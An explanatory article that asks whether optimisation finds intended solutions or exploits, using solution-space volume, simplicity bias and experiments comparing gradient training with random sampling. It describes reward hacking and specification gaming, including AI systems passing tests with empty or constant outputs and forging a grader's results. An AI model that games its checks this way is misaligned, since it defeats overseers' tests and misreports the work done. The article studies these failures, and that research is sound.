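# Predicting whether search finds the intended solution or an exploit from the volume of each

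## The question, the terms and a worked example

Designers in machine learning and several neighbouring fields build things by search. They choose how to score candidates, and an automatic procedure looks through a very large space of them for one with a high score. The candidates can be computer programs, designs for a simulated robot, or settings of the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the search optimises a proxy objective, a score that only approximates it. An intended solution scores well on the proxy by doing what the designers wanted, while an exploit scores well without doing it.

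GenProg, a system that mutates faulty programs until they pass a set of tests, once produced a simple exploit. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) include this story among 32 like it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and remark that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome.

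That remark reflects a more general proposal that a search finds whichever kind of solution takes up more of the space, and that simple solutions take up more. If that is right, someone could estimate the risk of an exploit before running the search. Researchers use the same idea to explain why neural networks do well on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise take up most of the space. The principle can therefore favour either the intended solution or the exploit. An exploit that returns an empty list is simpler than a program that sorts, but one that stores the right answer to each of ten thousand tests is much longer.

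### How the searches work

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the numbers that determine what those steps compute. The loss measures how far the outputs fall short on the training data. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out which small change would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each change from a small batch of training examples.

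Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It copies them, alters the copies at random and lets the highest scorers leave the most descendants. In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. The system's way of choosing actions is its policy. Training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Reward hacking means finding and using exploits during this kind of training.

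### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block upside down. Anyone watching the training would have spotted the failure, but the reward did not detect it.

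Researchers distinguish specification gaming from reward hacking in different ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and uses "reward hacking" when the focus is on exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties reward hacking to training and studies specification gaming in models that have already been trained. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Hacking in this sense has to make something the designers value worse, while an exploit in the broad sense only has to leave their wishes unmet.

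An exploit doesn't have to be cunning; an ordinary bug counts if the tests miss it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a programming task that called for the positive numbers in a list. A language model's code wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

In all these cases the exploit earns at least as much as the intended solution during training. Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, and it can happen even with a flawless reward. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). As retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent in a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else,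 the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behavior on the training levels and differed only once the coin was moved.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights both score well on the training data but differ on later data. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies) and on random effects such as the starting weights. The volume proposal is an attempt to describe those biases.

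Comparing volumes is most useful when the intended solution and the exploit score equally. In the coin game, both rules earned the same reward during training, so something else must have determined which one the agent learned, and volume is a candidate. Ties can also occur in specification gaming, for instance when a correct program and an incorrect one both pass every test. But an exploit may score higher than the intended solution, in which case the reward favours the exploit.

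Ties need not be exact, either. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Shields never earned any reward, so the training reward contained some evidence against this habit, but too little to matter. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved as intended. The more varied training had the same effect as better tests for a program.

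### Volume, basins and description length

The solution set contains every point in the search space that reaches a given score. Its volume is the probability that one random draw from a stated distribution over the space lands in it. The set is divided into exploits, with volume V_exploit, and intended solutions, with volume V_intended.

The definition specifies a probability distribution because ordinary geometric volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that this sometimes happens for real networks. If a weight has no effect on the network's behaviour over the data in question, it can take any value, so the region extends infinitely in that direction. They therefore also measure volume under the distribution used to initialise a network's weights before training, which gives every region a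 finite volume.

Those shares are extremely small. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave almost exactly like the trained ones is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That estimate covers only the region around a single trained network. The full set of networks with an equally good score is larger, but still too small for anyone to train a language model by guessing. Volumes are therefore useful only for comparison with each other.

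A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given kind of solution. The loss is usually pictured as height in a landscape, where the solution set is the floor of a valley and the basin is all the land that drains into it. Some authors use "basin" to mean the valley floor, which can cause confusion because a very wide area can drain into a narrow floor.

The description length of a thing is the length of the shortest complete set of instructions for producing it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The link between description length and volume is easiest to see when each bit of a program is chosen by coin toss. A particular 20-bit program then turns up 1,024 times as often as a particular 30-bit one, because each extra bit halves the chance.

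### Drawing at random until something passes

The simplest search draws candidates one at a time, tests each, and stops at the first that passes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls this procedure Guess and Check. It is a null model, a baseline for comparison with real searches.

Each draw is an exploit with probability V_exploit, an intended solution with probability V_intended, and otherwise a failure that changes nothing. For the search to end with an exploit on draw k, the first k − 1 draws must all fail and the next must be an exploit. The chance of that is (1 − V_exploit − V_intended)^(k−1) × V_exploit. Adding this up over every k gives

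P(exploit) = V_exploit / (V_exploit + V_intended).

The search takes an average of 1 / (V_exploit + V_intended) draws, so its expected length depends on the sum of the volumes. The ratio of the volumes determines how likely it is to find the exploit rather than the intended solution.

Suppose a search space holds a million candidate programs, of which 2 are correct and 400 are wrong but pass the visible tests. If every program is equally likely, the search ends with an exploit 400 times out of 402, or 99.5% of the time. The 200 to 1 ratio of exploits to correct programs is realistic for software repair. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) typically found hundreds to a thousand times more passing patches than correct ones.

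Now suppose the sampler encodes some knowledge of programming, so that it draws each correct program 300 times as often as each incorrect one. The two correct programs then count as much as 600 incorrect ones, and the chance of an exploit falls to 400 in 1,000, or 40%. A stronger test suite instead reduces the number of exploits. If it rejects 390 of the 400 incorrect programs and keeps both correct ones, ten exploits and two correct programs remain.

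| Sampler | Wrong programs that pass | Chance of ending with an exploit | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs equally likely | 400 | 99.5% | 2,488 |
| All programs equally likely | 10 | 83.3% | 83,333 |
| Correct programs favoured 300 to 1 | 400 | 40.0% | 1,001 |
| Correct programs favoured 300 to 1 | 10 | 1.6% | 1,640 |

The odds start at 200 to 1 in favour of the exploit. The new tests remove 97.5% of the exploits, which divides the odds by 40 and leaves 5 to 1, so the uninformed sampler still ends with an exploit five times in six. Using the better sampler with the original tests divides the odds by 300, which leaves 2 to 3. Using the new tests and the better sampler together brings the odds down to 1 to 60.

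The percentages assume that the search runs until something passes. If it is limited to 10,000 draws, the uninformed sampler returns an exploit about 98% of the time under the old tests and about 9% under the new ones, mostly because it now tends to return nothing. Stronger tests can make a search much less likely to return an exploit even when the share of exploits among the results that pass stays high.

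Extra draws do not improve that share. Stroebl and colleagues rest their case against repeated sampling, the practice of having a language model write programs until one passes, mainly on this point. They gave models of varying strength two sets of coding problems, then checked the programs that passed the ordinary tests against much more thorough ones. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among their passes. Some did so badly that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison.

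One of their results shows the share of wrong programs rising with the number of attempts, although each draw is independent of the last. This happens because the result pools many tasks. Easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain are more prone to false passes. The result is consistent with the formula, which holds for one task at a time. The average over tasks can change even when the ratio for each task stays the same.

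### Where the ratio can mislead

The count may rest on the wrong probability distribution. In the example, the same million programs under the same tests gave 99.5% or 40% depending only on the sampler. Language models also differ widely as samplers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran current models through the same 25 scenarios, with the same loopholes. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences in capability don't seem to explain such gaps. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend in attempted cheating as models became more capable, and it points to the way developers train them. For neural networks, the design of the network strongly affects which solutions are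 likely. *Neural Redshift* (2024) revisits an experiment in which random weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on new data. The result held with a different loss function but disappeared with a network that lacked the usual bias towards simple functions.

A real search also follows a path, which may not lead to the solutions with the most volume. For example, a row of 100 positions might have exploits at positions 10 to 19 and the one intended solution at position 60. Drawing positions at random until one is a solution finds an exploit 10 times out of 11. But if the ground slopes down towards position 60 from everywhere beyond position 24, a search that starts at a random position and walks downhill will reach the intended solution 76 times in 100. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample solutions strictly in proportion to their volume, but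 they defend a looser version of the claim that compares whole regions. Evidence on how closely gradient descent tracks random sampling is mixed, and Pakman and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the amount of training data.

Finally, the rewards may be unequal. The null model stops at the first pass, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving towards whatever scores higher. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game whose designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy was then to circle endlessly, hitting the same blocks, regardless of how much of the search space such policies took up. They also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Suppose an exploit takes up a millionth of the space and the intended solution a thousandth, but the exploit scores higher. A search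 that stops at the first pass ends with the exploit about once in a thousand runs. One that makes three million draws and keeps the best scorer ends with it 95% of the time. In the second search, the exploit's small volume only delays its discovery, by a million draws on average.

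## Why simple solutions take up more of the search space

Nobody can count the solutions in most real search spaces, so comparing volumes requires a proxy that is easier to estimate. Description length is the main candidate because of a theorem about random computer programs that Leonid Levin proved in 1974.

### Random programs

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* introduces the idea with monkeys at typewriters. On a typewriter with M keys, every text of 1,000 characters has the same probability, 1/M^1000, whether it is patterned or gibberish. Suppose instead that a computer runs whatever the monkey types. The 21-character program `print "01" 500 times;` outputs 1,000 alternating digits, so that string now has a probability of at least 1/M^21. A string of 1,000 digits with no pattern has no such short program, so the monkey would have to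 type more or less the whole string.

The formal version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length, usually in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the string x. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x. No method can compute K(x) for every string. The monkey's program shows that the alternating string needs at most 21 characters, but proving that nothing shorter works would require establishing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general test can identify them.

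When coin tosses determine the program, the shortest program for x comes up with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x has at least that probability. Longer programs may also output x, but by Levin's theorem, all the programs for x together have a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)).

### From programs to network weights

A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and its weights are not a program in the usual sense. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that covers any fixed rule, or map, for turning inputs into outputs. Suppose a map has 2^n possible inputs, many of which give the same output. Given the map and n, one can run the map on every input and rank the outputs by the share of inputs that produce them. At most eight outputs can each have a share of an eighth or more, so three bits are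 enough to pick any one of them from the list. In general, picking out an output x with share P(x) takes about log2(1/P(x)) bits.

The map, the number n and this label completely describe x. If the map is simple, the label accounts for nearly all the length of that description, so K(x) cannot be much more than log2(1/P(x)). Therefore P(x) cannot be much more than 2^(−K(x)). Having a large share gives an output a short description, so a complex output cannot have a large share.

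Dingle and colleagues also require the map to have far more inputs than outputs, many outputs and some nonlinearity. Its outputs should not be mostly pseudorandom, meaning that they look patternless although a short program produces them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the argument to neural networks. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the network's weights as its input and gives the function that the network then computes as its output. P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f. In other words, it is the volume of f under the distribution that supplies the weights. The map counts as simple because a short procedure describes it: read the weights, put them into the network, and run the network on every input. The resulting bound is

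P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the complexity of f, since the true value cannot be computed. Each extra bit of complexity divides the upper bound on the probability of f by 2^a, and the constant b raises or lowers the bound by the same factor for all functions. Both constants depend on the map and on the method of estimating complexity, but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing log2 of the number of possible outputs by the greatest complexity among them. They set b to zero by default and use a small sample to adjust it if necessary.

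Estimates of K usually come from compression. A function of seven yes/no inputs has 128 possible input patterns, so its answers, listed in a fixed order, form a string of 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues process this string with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, similar to the one used in zip files. The algorithm cuts the string into words, starting a new word whenever it reaches a pattern that has not occurred before, so a repetitive string yields few words. The estimate is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log2(128), which is 7. A strictly alternating string has three words and scores 21, while a string of all zeros or all ones scores 7 by definition. Compression can miss a pattern completely, so the digits of π would score as highly complex even though a short program generates them.

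### Sampling untrained networks

To test the bound, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes/no output. It can compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew random weights from several distributions, ten billion times for one and ten million times for the others, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up over and over, and all the frequent ones had low complexity. If all functions had the same volume, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

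Ranked by frequency, the functions followed Zipf's law, under which the function at rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. For 2^128 functions, this gives the most common one a probability of about 1 in 89 and the rarest a probability some 39 orders of magnitude lower. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion. The theory does not guarantee this result, because its derivation is rigorous only for very complex outputs, and a description of the network is not short compared with a 128-bit string. The good fit at this small size is therefore an experimental finding, and it also holds for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical expression that computes the function.

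Counting is infeasible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a mathematical model of very wide networks with random weights, to estimate the probability that random weights would give the right labels to all 10,000 images in a training set. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, this probability fell by many orders of magnitude. Weights that memorise arbitrary answers therefore take up far less volume than weights that fit a real pattern, which suggests that exploits that store the answers to the tests also take up little volume. Pakman and colleagues accordingly treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, though researchers still dispute how closely gradient training follows these probabilities.

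The bias has been proved for the simplest kind of network, the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the sum is above zero. With n binary inputs, there are 2^n possible input patterns. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a random perceptron is equally likely to answer 1 on any number of them from 0 to 2^n − 1. This holds as long as each weight has an even chance of being positive or negative. For example, with two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four choices of sign give perceptrons that answer 1 on three, two, one and none of the four patterns.

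The function that always returns 0 is the only one that answers 1 on no patterns, so it has the full probability of 2^(−n), or one draw in 128 with seven inputs. Many different functions answer 1 on about half the patterns, and the same probability is divided among them. Returning a constant, the crudest kind of exploit, is therefore among the most common behaviors of an untrained perceptron. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding standard hidden layers strengthens this imbalance in very wide networks.

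### Where the bias weakens or disappears

The bound is compatible with a map that has no bias, in which every output is equally likely. It implies only that any output with an unusually high probability must be simple, and even that depends on the map being simple. Dingle and colleagues found the expected bias toward simple outputs in models of financial trading, a biological daily clock and RNA folding, and in a set of rules for drawing plants. In each case, half of the inputs produced at most 3% of the outputs.

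They also built a map that did not follow this pattern. It multiplied the input by a 32 × 32 table of random plus and minus ones, then turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1. More than half the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. The table contained so much arbitrary detail that it determined which outputs were common. In a second version, they filled the table by repeating its first row, shifted by one place each time. Simplicity bias appeared only when that first row was simple.

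Network designs also vary in how complex their typical functions are. In *Neural Redshift*, the experimenters gave networks random weights, ran them on a regular grid of inputs and measured how wavy or how compressible the resulting pattern was. Several common components pushed the functions towards simplicity:

- ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero
- layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range
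- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output

Large weights, other activation functions such as sine waves, and steps that multiply internal signals together had the opposite effect. Greater depth usually did too, except in ReLU networks. Width made no difference. A network built to have no preference among frequencies produced patterns like white noise and was practically useless when trained.

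*Neural Redshift* reports the same pattern for text, based on 100-token sequences from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, with 1,000 random draws of its weights. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. Switching its activation function to ReLU made them simpler still, and switching to sine waves made them more complex. Simple functions therefore take up most of the space in popular designs, but this depends on the choice of design.

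Even within one design, the spread of the random weights can matter a great deal. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used ten-layer networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 makes these networks chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but a random draw nearly always gave a complex one.

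This happens because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their combined probability is about 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar total share, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues saw when the weights had a standard deviation of 1. With a = 0.8, a function that is 60 bits more complex is 2^48 times less likely, but there are 2^60 times as many like it, so as a group they are 4,096 times more likely. The effect persisted after training. Networks with widely spread weights tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 1 most often learned simpler ones.

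### What the bound implies for exploits

If an exploit's description is 20 bits shorter than the intended solution's and a = 1, the exploit's ceiling is 2^20 (about a million) times higher. The slopes that Dingle and colleagues report for their maps show that this ratio is very sensitive to a.

| Map | Slope a | Effect of 20 fewer bits on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, standard weights | about 1 | about 1,000,000 times higher |
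| Financial trading model | 0.60 | 4,096 times higher |
| RNA folding | 0.32 | 84 times higher |
| Daily clock model | 0.31 | 74 times higher |
| Plant-drawing rules | 0.13 | 6 times higher |

An exploit is also seldom a single function. If a test suite checks 64 of the 128 input patterns, 2^64 functions pass it, and only one of them is also correct on the other 64 patterns. The volumes of the incorrect functions add up, as they did for the 400 incorrect programs in the earlier example, so an intended solution can be simpler than every individual exploit and still have less volume than all of them combined.

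A simple function has a higher ceiling, but its volume can be far below it. A perceptron, for example, returns 0 when all its inputs are zero, because the weighted sum is then zero whatever the weights. The function that always returns 1 therefore has zero volume, although it is exactly as simple as the function that always returns 0. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives a milder example from RNA, in which two equally simple shapes differ 560-fold in probability because the chemistry makes one of them hard to form.

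Dingle and colleagues show that, ignoring a constant factor, outputs at least D bits below their ceilings have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−D), which is 1 in 512 for ten bits. A random draw will therefore usually produce an output close to its ceiling, so the ceilings are a fair guide to what kind of solution turns up. They are much less reliable for a particular exploit chosen in advance, which may be one of the exceptions.

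Transformers, the design behind current language models, have exceptions of this kind. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) examines two functions that are simple to describe. PARITY returns whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, and FIRST returns the first bit. For long enough strings, the weights that compute either function have a total volume of zero. This is because a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs where changing any single bit does not change the output. PARITY and FIRST have no such inputs, since changing the first bit always changes the output. The proof does not rule out the function that returns whether ones outnumber zeros, because changing one bit rarely changes the majority, and transformers learn that function reliably.

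### Simple in which language?

FIRST looks simple in English and in any programming language, but it may not be simple for a transformer, which represents functions with weights. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. When they drew weights uniformly from −10 to 10, changing one bit of the input changed the answer much less often in transformers than in LSTMs. The gap narrowed with the smaller starting weights that engineers use in practice. After training, transformers did far better on functions that depend on only a few of the bits, even when a tenth of the training labels were wrong, but LSTMs have the better record on PARITY.

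The choice of language changes K(x) by at most a constant. That constant is negligible for strings with millions of bits of complexity, but it can easily exceed 20 bits, so the exploit may be shorter than the intended solution in one language and longer in another. For example, GenProg's empty-list exploit would be `return []` in Python, which is barely shorter than `return sorted(x)` because sorting is built in. In a language without a built-in sort, the same exploit saves many lines.

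None of these experiments measured the complexity of an actual exploit, so any ranking of exploits by simplicity is informal. A program that returns a constant is about as short as a program can be in any ordinary language. A program that forges a grader's output is longer, because it has to find where the grader records its result, write a pass there in the right format and make sure nothing overwrites it. If the task is to add two numbers, the honest solution is much shorter than the forgery. If the task is to write a compiler, the forgery is probably shorter, because its length depends on the grader and not on the task.

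The length also depends on what information is already available. Dingle and colleagues' derivation starts from conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces x when certain facts are given. A forgery that has to spell out a file path and a data format is long. If the program can copy the path and format from existing files, it avoids most of that length.

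## Whether gradient training lands where the volume is

Simplicity bias describes networks with random weights, but useful networks are trained. Volumes predict the outcome of training only if gradient descent ends at each kind of solution about as often as random sampling would. Researchers have tested this by checking whether the two procedures produce the same functions and whether the resulting networks do equally well on new data.

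### Comparing the two function by function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) measures how often training produces each function and compares this with the function's Bayesian probability. That probability is the chance of ending with the function if one draws random weights until some fit every training example.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody can list a network's answers to every possible image, so they counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on 10,000 other images a million times, from different starting weights, and stopped each run once every training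 label was right. The share of runs that end at a given labelling of the test images measures the size of that labelling's basin of attraction.

Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the Bayesian probabilities. They again used Gaussian processes, which match a network exactly only when it is infinitely wide. With squared error as the loss, they could sample labellings directly from the Gaussian process. Cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, required a second approximation called expectation propagation, which may be why the match with gradient training was looser.

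With squared error, the 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the Bayesian probability and 97.7% of the training runs. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of each total. Their Bayesian and training probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, a very small gap given that the average labelling has a probability of 1 in 10^30. Average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for training.

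The correlation also held for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), 45,000 film reviews and a set of 301 ionosphere measurements, across several network designs and SGD variants. It became tighter as the number of training images of digits rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

The agreement between gradient training and the Bayesian probabilities was much weaker when a fifth of the training labels were random. Labellings found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Test error was 13.4% for gradient training and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels make the volumes less unequal, so other influences on training matter more.

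The optimiser's settings had smaller effects. Raising the batch size, the number of examples behind each weight change, from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the Bayesian probability does not depend on batch size. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, then brought the error down to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. About a third of the real training runs produced labellings that never appeared in these samples. They conclude that volume explains why networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser accounts for smaller differences in how well they generalise.

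### Guess-and-check

One objection is that real networks are not infinitely wide. Guess-and-check, the random search described earlier, avoids this approximation by testing random weights in an ordinary network, but it can need too many draws to be practical. If a network's answers were coin tosses, it would get 32 yes/no labels right about once in 4.3 billion draws, and each extra label would double the expected number of draws.

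*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis on the basis of an experiment that used no optimiser. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had trained one network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that used no gradients. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimiser was not the main cause. Chiang and colleagues instead drew every weight of LeNet, a small image network, uniformly between −1 and 1 until it fit between 2 and 32 training examples from two classes of images. A network of this size can fit the examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks found by this guess-and-check method had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

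In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with similar training loss, and that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most of the guessed networks have higher losses. Networks that get every label right can still differ in loss, because loss also reflects how confident the answers are. But in a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes the answers more confident without changing any of them, so Chiang and colleagues divided out the size of the weights before computing the loss.

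Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, dispute both the training setup and the normalisation. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the outputs are large. Once the network labels the training images correctly, the loss is nearly zero, the gradients are tiny and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy barely changed, because the scale of the weights does not affect its answers.

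They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them. For this task, the best solutions take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, yet SGD finds them. This is partly because SGD keeps lowering the loss after the labels are right, whereas guess-and-check stops there. Lower loss cannot fully explain SGD's advantage, because SGD runs stopped after one pass through the data had losses similar to those of guessed networks and still did better at equal loss.

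The measured effect of network size depends on how the loss is normalised. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein used a different correction, based on how fast a network's output changes with its input, which better measures how far an image lies from the boundary between the two classes. At a fixed level of this corrected loss, guess-and-check became less accurate as width increased. Average accuracy, which needs no correction, hardly changed with width for guess-and-check but improved for SGD. Extra depth usually made both methods worse.

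That pattern does not seem to hold in general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth.

Peleg and Hein compared the two methods on at most 32 training images, because guess-and-check takes too long beyond that. They suspect that depth would stop hurting guess-and-check with enough data, but could not test this.

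### Estimating volumes without guessing

Physicists have methods for measuring regions too small to find by random sampling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, used molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test performance, on four tasks. The logarithm of such a volume is called entropy in physics. At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods, which is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded at a width of 1,000. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already found that the largest-volume solutions had very high test accuracy on a small task, a spiral dataset.

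If the solutions that occupy the largest volume generalise better than the trained networks do, training is not finding them. One example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and does well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorising stage to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass before it can form a crystal. Gradient training gets trapped among solutions that do not generalise, although the solutions that generalise have much more volume.

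Even a trained network that generalises may differ from a typical one. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by volume and networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, both mastered a task in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). The experimenters then made both groups memorise noisy new data. Accuracy on the original task stayed at about 95% in the sampled networks but fell to about 75% in the trained ones. Matching test scores are therefore weaker evidence that training finds typical networks than the matching functions that Mingard and colleagues looked for.

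### Wang–Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained why Peleg and Hein's results conflicted with those of Yang and colleagues. They tested larger training sets than guess-and-check can handle, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Such a network has finitely many possible weight settings, so volume is a count of settings. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

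They wanted the number of settings at each pair of training and test accuracies. Picture a grid with one cell for each pair. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, keeps an estimate of the number of networks in each cell and corrects it during a random walk:

1. All estimates start at 1, and the walk starts from some network.
2. The algorithm flips a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine in these experiments) and measures the accuracies of the new network.
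3. If the new cell has a lower estimate than the old one, the walk moves there. If its estimate is 100 times higher, the walk moves only once in 100 tries.
4. The algorithm multiplies the estimate for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor that starts at about 2.7, which makes that cell harder to enter again.
5. Once the walk has visited all cells about equally often, the algorithm replaces the factor with its square root and starts a new round with finer corrections. It stops when the factor is almost exactly 1.

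If one cell holds 1,000 times as many networks as another, an unguided walk spends about 1,000 times as long there. The visits even out only when the estimate for the first cell is also 1,000 times higher, so even visits show that the estimates are in the right proportions. The method can therefore compare a common kind of network with an extremely rare one.

Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among ten classes. They restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a ten-point range around the most common value. Even with these limits, the longest run took 645 hours. Among networks that fitted every training image, the number of networks fell so steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy that a network drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy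 close to it. The table compares this accuracy with the average for the same kind of binary network trained by gradient descent.

| Images and network | 30 training images: random / gradient descent | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
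| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

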